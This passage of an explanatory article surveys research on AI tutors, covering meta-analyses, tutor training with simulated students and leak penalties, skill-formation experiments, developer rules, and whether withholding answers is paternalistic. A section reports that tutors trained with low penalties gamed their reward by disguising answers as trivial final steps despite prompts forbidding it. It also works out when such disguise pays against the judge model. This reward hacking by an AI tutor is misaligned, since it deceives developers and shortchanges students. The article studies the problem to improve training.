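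There are signs of something similar in research on AI in education. Barshay (2026) reports in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* that all 39 meta-analyses of the subject found substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor in Indiana, audited 14 of them and found serious flaws, including impossible statistics and references that did not exist. Those 14 papers have more than 3,000 citations. A Nature journal retracted one meta-analysis almost a year after publishing it. O'Neill also found that two thirds of journals' calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits.

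Some of the pooled studies had the same problem with control groups as the Nigerian trial, in a more extreme form. In one, nursing students who studied for three hours a week with an instructor and AI did better than students who had no study sessions. Another study measured how anxious students felt after chatting with a bot, rather than how much they learned.

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, a larger reanalysis with similar results, drew 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses and found severe publication bias and extreme differences between studies. NEPC, an education policy center at the University of Colorado, quotes the paper's conclusion that a positive effect is plausible but the evidence does not justify concrete recommendations for schools.

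Some reviews find little or no evidence of publication bias. Stanford SCALE lists a September 2026 meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics, by Anselm Strohmaier and colleagues, that found an average effect of 0.57 SD and no sign of this bias. That average is higher than the main effect in any of the African trials, Tennessee or Taipei. Even if every study had been published, narrow tests, immediate tests or tests taken with AI could have made the average this high. Evans and Yuan's review found little sign of publication bias in education research more broadly, since the median effect was similar in journal articles (0.09 SD) and other papers (0.11 SD). They suggest that small pilots may show larger effects because they are easier to run well.

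### Stanford's review of 52 studies

Walker and colleagues took a stricter approach than most of the meta-analyses. Stanford's collection held 1,686 papers on AI in education by the end of June 2026. A language model screened the newer papers, then researchers read 97 of them and judged that 32 gave strong causal evidence. Adding 20 studies from the previous edition brought the total to 52, of which 42 examined tools for students.

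Only five of those 42 studies took place in American schools, and two of the five were randomized. One was the companion experiment in Tennessee, with 6,997 students, and the other tested an interactive AI textbook on 58 high school students. The remaining three were the ALEKS analysis and two comparisons of Coursemojo users with other students. Most of the other American studies took place at universities.

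The review's 52 studies do not include the trials in Nigeria and Ghana or at Harvard. Its search relied heavily on one preprint server, so it may have missed some of them. The Nigerian trial might also have failed the review's standards for keeping the groups comparable, because many more control students missed the final test. The Maryland study and Oreopoulos and Low's paper on Khanmigo came out after the June cutoff.

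Walker and colleagues conclude that AI seems more likely to help when students use it to understand new material than when they have it do their work, though neither use helped consistently. Several tutors and hint tools did no better than ordinary practice software or written materials. Students often enjoyed working with AI more even when they learned no more from it, so satisfaction surveys are a poor way to measure learning.

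The evidence in the review is less clear about how a tutor should behave. In an experiment with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the answer and an explanation from GPT-5 scored higher on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. This seems to contradict the Turkish result, in which the hint-giving tutor did better than the plain chatbot. But the American students had apparently already tried the tasks when GPT-5 gave them feedback, while many of the Turkish students asked for the answer before trying the problem.

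## Training assistants that help people learn

A developer can't run a five-month trial for every new version of a tutor. Training needs a score within seconds or minutes, and the quickest scores to collect do not measure learning.

### Why approval can favor the answer

Developers shape chat assistants largely through people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The developer fits a scoring model, called a reward model, to these choices and then trains the assistant to write replies that score highly. In the standard version, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one reply to the other. If 70 percent of raters prefer a full solution to a hint, the solution scores higher by

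ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.85

and training makes full solutions more common. Whether the student can solve a similar problem next week doesn't enter the calculation.

*Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor* (Nam, Gottesman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sixth grader who is stuck on a problem. In a long conversation, a tutor might start by asking what the student already knows. Training a model on single replies can lead it to give the solution instead, because that training treats each reply as if the conversation ended there.

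Students' own ratings don't reliably measure how much they learned. In Turkey, students who practiced with GPT Base rated their learning about as highly as control students did but scored lower. Teaching experts are better raters, but they also judge the conversation rather than what the student remembers.

Usage records don't help much either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that they cover huge numbers of people but show them using existing skills, not forming new ones. Controlled studies can measure whether people form new skills, but only in small groups.

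### Instructions in the prompt

The method that takes the fewest resources is a tutoring prompt, and Nam and colleagues used a typical one as their baseline. They instructed Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, to act as an online tutor for a sixth grader. They told it to ask questions to find out what the student knew, correct mistakes without giving the solution, and keep an easily distracted student on the problem.

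Models trained to answer questions often give away the answer when they are supposed to tutor. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) had several models tutor a simulated student in mathematics and used a separate language model to check for leaked solutions. GPT-4o leaked the solution in 35 percent of conversations, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 in 47 percent.

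Newer tutors seem to give direct solutions less often. In Sierra Leone, 2.1 percent of Gemini's messages contained one. An average conversation had about eight Gemini messages, so at most around 17 percent of conversations included a direct solution. Part of the improvement may come from training and part from teachers, who wrote the opening prompts.

### Training on teaching dialogues

Further training can directly change how the model responds. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect conversations in which a tutor behaves well. For each tutor message, they give the model the conversation up to that point and adjust the model so that it is more likely to produce the words the tutor wrote. After thousands of examples, the model tends to respond to "I'm stuck" with a question, because the tutors in the examples did.

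Google trained LearnLM on teaching dialogues and on people's preferences between replies. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe such preferences as costly to collect. When Google switched to training the model to follow teaching instructions, the right reply depended on those instructions. The same student message might call for a hint under one teacher's instructions and a worked example under another's.

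In the simulated tutoring sessions, LearnLM 2.0 Flash gave away the solution in only 0.9 percent of conversations and got the highest score for teaching quality. But the simulated student's success rate rose by 4.3 percentage points after its conversations with LearnLM, compared with 33.1 points after those with GPT-4o. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suspect that LearnLM's training penalized giving away solutions too heavily, so the model withheld help that the student needed.

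Real students in England did much better with what appears to be the same version of LearnLM. On the next topic, they did about as well as students who had chatted with human tutors. The simulation may have underestimated LearnLM. Or the human reviewers may have fixed its main weakness, since they most often edited its messages to keep conversations from dragging on.

Training a model to imitate good teaching can also make it worse. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simulated conversations that other models had approved as good teaching. Afterward, it gave away the solution in 36 percent of conversations, up from 29 percent, and its score on a set of grade school word problems fell from 86.8 to 79.5 percent. Adak and colleagues conclude that this kind of training teaches the form of tutoring but not how to weigh conflicting goals, such as helping the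 student finish and making the student think.

### Practice with a simulated student

Reinforcement learning can score a whole conversation by its result. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had their tutor, another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, talk to a second language model that simulated the student. They chose 10,000 mathematics problems that the student model solved between 1 and 60 percent of the time.

The two models discussed a problem for up to 16 turns. The student model then answered it several times, and the share of correct answers was the solve rate. A third model judged whether the tutor had given away the answer and whether its help had been useful, answering each question twice. The tutor lost a penalty, λ, if any of the four verdicts was negative:

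reward = solve rate − λ × (1 if any verdict is negative, otherwise 0)

Suppose the last step of a problem is 2 + 3, and the tutor handles it in three different ways:

| What the tutor does | Solve rate | Verdict | Reward, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the answer, 5 | 1.0 | Rejected | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Gives useful hints | 0.7 | Accepted | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Asks vague questions | 0.3 | Accepted | 0.3 | 0.3 |

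During training, the tutor has eight separate conversations about each problem. The algorithm makes the tutor's messages more probable if the conversation they came from scored above the group's average, and less probable if it scored below. With no penalty, the average in the table is 0.67, so training mostly reinforces stating the answer. With λ = 0.75, the average is 0.42, and training reinforces only the hints.

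The results on 500 new problems broadly followed this logic:

| | Rise in solve rate, in points | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Raising the penalty from zero to 0.5 reduced leaks by 64 points but reduced the gain in solve rate by only about 5 points. Most of the simulated student's improvement therefore didn't require the tutor to reveal the answer. The pattern is uneven at higher penalties, perhaps because training runs differ by chance.

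### How a tutor could game the reward

A tutor could also do all the work and leave the student a trivial last step, such as "What is 2 + 3?" The student model answers correctly every time, so if the judge model accepts this as a question, the reward is 1.0, higher than for any real hint in the table. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues saw tutors trained with low penalties do this even when the prompt forbade it.

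A larger penalty, λ, lowers the average reward for disguised answers only if the judge sometimes catches them. That average is 1 − λ × (chance of being caught), which is higher than the 0.7 for honest hints whenever the chance is below 0.3 ÷ λ. For honest hints to score higher, the judge has to catch more than 40 percent of disguised answers when λ = 0.75, or more than 20 percent when λ = 1.5.

Large penalties create the opposite problem when the judge makes mistakes. If it wrongly rejects 30 percent of good hints and λ is 1.5, hints earn an average of 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.25. Vague questions, which the judge would not mistake for answers, still earn 0.3. Training would then produce a tutor that avoids revealing answers but gives students little help.

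Splitting teaching quality into several scores gives a developer more control, but the scores have to be combined carefully. *PEARL* (2026), a method for training tutors that teach by asking questions, uses a judge model to score each conversation on several aspects of teaching. If a developer averages the scores, the aspect that varies most between conversations can dominate training, even if it matters least. *PEARL* instead compares conversations on each aspect separately, then averages the results. This balances the aspects, but the scores still come from a model that reads the conversation.

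Even a perfect judge would not fix a more basic flaw, which is that the student model in this setup never learns anything. Its later answers improve because the conversation is still in its prompt, so the solve rate measures assisted performance on the same problem. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a true measure of learning would be a delayed test of whether students can apply what they learned.

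### Choosing the tutor's next move

Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose the kind of message the tutor should send, and an ordinary language model to write it. The tutor could send four kinds of message: instruction, encouragement, a question, or an attempt to bring the student back to the problem. For training data, they had Claude 3 Sonnet write 3,000 imaginary tutoring conversations about one problem on average speed. A language model then described the student at each point in a conversation using 25 features, such as whether the student was asking a question or had expressed positive feelings.

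The reward for a conversation was +1 if the student solved the problem within 20 turns and −1 otherwise. The algorithm used the 3,000 conversations to estimate the eventual reward for each move in each situation. If the estimated reward was 0.5 for asking a question and 0.4 for instructing, the tutor would ask a question, even if instructing was more likely to produce a correct answer on the next turn.

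The trained tutor helped the simulated student solve the speed problem more often than the prompted tutor did. On seven new problems, its advantage was too small to distinguish from chance, so it had probably learned more about getting the student through that one problem than about teaching in general.

Even the first result may overstate the quality of the teaching, because the reward had no penalty for revealing the solution. The prompted tutor had instructions not to reveal it, but the trained tutor's prompt omitted them. The reward also shrank with each turn. If it shrank by 10 percent a turn, solving the problem on turn 4 would earn 0.66 and on turn 12 only 0.28, while ending without a solution would earn −0.12. Taking eight extra turns would lower the reward about half as much as never solving the problem, which is a strong incentive to hurry the student.

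Other teams score each message by what the student is likely to do next. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025), the researchers gathered possible replies from human tutors and language models at each point in a conversation. One model predicted whether the student's next answer would be correct, and GPT-4o rated the teaching. They then trained a small model to prefer the better replies. Scoring each message makes training easier because the algorithm doesn't have to infer which of ten messages led to success. But a correct next answer is even weaker evidence of lasting learning than a solved problem.

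### Why simulated students and quality ratings can mislead

A language model playing a struggling student usually knows more than the student would. Adak and colleagues list several problems this can cause. The model may feign confusion and then recover after almost any hint, or it may perform better than the student should. It may reveal details of its assigned profile, which makes its difficulties easy to diagnose. It may also respond to teaching differently from a real student. Teachers who reviewed simulated students found them unrealistically attentive.

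All of these make tutoring look easier than it is. Real students in Tennessee replied "idk" to Khanmigo, asked it for jokes or didn't write to it at all. A tutor trained only with a cooperative partner never practices getting a reluctant student to start, which is the hardest part of the job.

Adak and colleagues warn of circularity when the simulated student and the judge share blind spots. If both treat long, encouraging explanations as helpful, the tutor will learn to write them, and its test scores will rise whether or not real students benefit. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues reduced this risk by using a different model to check for leaks after training, but models from different companies can still have similar biases.

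Ratings of teaching quality can also fail to show whether students learned. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues examined, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only ten measured learning in people, and only one of those tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new problems. They also cite a tutor called Ruffle&Riley that increased students' engagement but produced no significant short-term advantage over reading. Someone rating only its conversations would probably have approved of it.

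Testing with real students is slow and needs many of them. To reliably detect a difference of 0.05 SD on a delayed quiz, a developer would need about 12,500 students, split evenly between two versions of the tutor. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues get 80,000 simulated conversations from one pass through the 10,000 problems, without recruiting anyone. Simulation is therefore useful for quickly discarding bad tutors, such as those that leak nearly every answer, but choosing between two decent ones requires real students and a later test without the tutor.

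This is more feasible for a large company than it sounds. A service with millions of students could invite some of them to take a short quiz a week later and use the results to train its tutor, or at least to check whether the scores it can collect sooner predict learning. The Taipei team did something similar on a small scale when it used earlier students' records to choose problems.

### When an assistant doesn't know what the person wants

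The developer of an AI tutor can assume that the user is there to learn. But someone who asks a general assistant to fix a formula may be a student with an assignment or an accountant with a deadline, and their messages could be identical.

The best reply depends on how likely the person is to want practice and how harmful each mistake would be. Suppose that giving the answer to someone who wants practice does 3 units of harm, and giving hints to someone who needs the answer does 1. If p is the probability that the person wants practice, hints are better when 3p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is above 25 percent. If asking "Do you want the answer or a hint?" does 0.2 units of harm, asking is better than either when p is between about 7 and 80 percent.

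The penalties are invented, but they are unequal because someone who gets an unwanted hint can still ask for the answer, while a student who has seen the answer can't attempt the problem fresh. An assistant that asked this question before every reply would soon annoy people, so it needs other clues, such as an earlier remark about an exam.

Companies partly avoid the problem by letting users say what they want. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has Learning and Explanatory modes, ChatGPT has a Study Mode, and Google has Guided Learning, which the Sierra Leone trial tested in classrooms. Outside a classroom, students can easily leave these modes, and most Tennessee students made little use of a tutor that was one click away.

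### Programmers learning a new tool

Two studies from 2026 tested the effects of using a general assistant for unfamiliar or effortful work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in one of its fellowship programs. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half could use an assistant running GPT-4o, which would write the complete code if they asked. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

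The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but chance could explain that difference.

The programmers' loss was 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the control group's score. Reports often give it as 17 percent, the same figure as in Turkey, but the Turkish figure is relative to the control group's score. In standard deviations, the programmers' loss was 0.74, with a 95 percent range of roughly 0.2 to 1.3, so the study gives good evidence of a loss but does not estimate its size precisely.

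Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix code | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
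| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69 percent, about the same as those who worked without AI. As with GPT Tutor in Turkey, thoughtful use seems to have avoided the loss without raising scores much. That is uncertain, because people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or skilled.

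The instructions also matter. Participants knew that a quiz would follow, but they were told to work as fast as possible and got a flat fee. These conditions resemble many jobs fairly well, but they also make it sensible to have AI write the code.

### Giving up after the AI is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments, with 1,222 Americans recruited online, that tested whether people try less hard after using AI. One group worked on fractions or reading questions with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each fraction problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". After about ten minutes the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more questions alone. Participants could skip any question, and their pay didn't depend on their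 answers.

| | Solved, after AI | Solved, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the loss because of how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with AI could pass that check by copying its answers. This removed 43 of 163 control participants and only 6 of 191 in the AI group, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded people based on a test given before anyone had the AI. The loss shrank from 0.45 to 0.20 SD, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

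In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, compared with 76 percent for those who had asked for hints or clarification. People who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89 percent, well above the 77 percent in the control group, which had no AI either. Having an AI and not using it can't have improved their fractions, so people who used the AI differently must also have differed in skill or motivation. These differences, which the easy test at the start did not detect, could also explain why those who asked for hints did better than those who asked for answers.

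The experiments show that a few minutes of getting answers can make people do worse on the next few questions. They don't show a lasting loss of persistence, because the test came immediately afterward. Skipping a question may also mean something different for someone earning about $3 than for a student who needs to pass a course.

Grace Liu and colleagues call tutoring modes "band-aids" and doubt they will solve the problem, because the temptation to hand work to AI is everywhere. They want developers to train assistants for people's long-term abilities as well as their immediate satisfaction. They also say it is an open question whether an assistant that guides people with questions would avoid the loss, so their results don't yet show that tutoring modes are inadequate.

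### What developers' rules say

Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for its models, a developer's instructions take precedence over a user's when the two conflict. When OpenAI introduced the rules in 2024, one of its examples was a tutor for a ninth-grade algebra student, which the developer had instructed to give hints one step at a time and not the answer. A school can therefore set a limit that its students can't remove by asking.

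Without such an instruction, the user has more control. In a later version, OpenAI explained that users and developers can override most of the guidelines, within limits it sets. The October 2026 revision, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation and includes human agency among its five values. Under this revision, models should ordinarily treat a person's instructions as the clearest signal of what they value, so an adult who asks for an answer should usually get it.

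Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, deals with dependence more directly. It says reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is against their interests.

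These rules describe the behavior the companies want, and training has to produce that behavior. A rater who sees only a request and a reply can't tell whether the person would, on reflection, endorse relying on the assistant, so the rules run into the same difficulty as tutoring. Raters would need to know the person's goals and, ideally, how the person felt about the help a month later.

### Is it paternalistic to withhold answers?

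People have good reasons to object when software withholds an answer it could easily give. Most adults don't want to learn everything they ask about. An accountant with a deadline can judge the time available better than the assistant can, and may have decided years ago that spreadsheet formulas aren't worth memorizing. Responding with a series of questions would waste the accountant's time and treat a reasonable decision as a weakness.

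The usual reply to the objection that limiting help is paternalistic is to let users choose the limits, by switching on a study mode or asking for hints. This answers much of the objection, but it works only if users can tell when they need a limit. The Turkish students who used GPT Base didn't notice that they had learned less. Adults may judge better. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who worked without AI reported learning more than those who used it, and they had in fact learned more.

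People may also choose differently at different times. A student might turn on a study mode in September and turn it off at midnight before an assignment is due. An assistant could let students decide in advance how hard it should be to turn the mode off. For example, they could choose to require one attempt at a problem first. This would favor the student's earlier choice, though the student would have made both.

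Someone other than the child often decides whether a tutor should give the child answers. Teachers already decide which exercises to set and whether to allow calculators, and they use the same authority when they instruct a tutor to withhold answers. A company's decision to withhold answers from every user who seems young or sounds like a student is harder to justify, because the company will often guess wrong and the user may have nobody else to ask.

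Assistants can also give the answer, explain the step that caused the trouble and offer a similar problem to try, rather than refusing or simply answering. The Berlin and Middlebury results suggest that an assistant can give answers and still teach. For an adult who hasn't asked for a lesson, this approach is a better default than withholding the answer. Few people may accept the offer of another problem, but reading it takes only a second.
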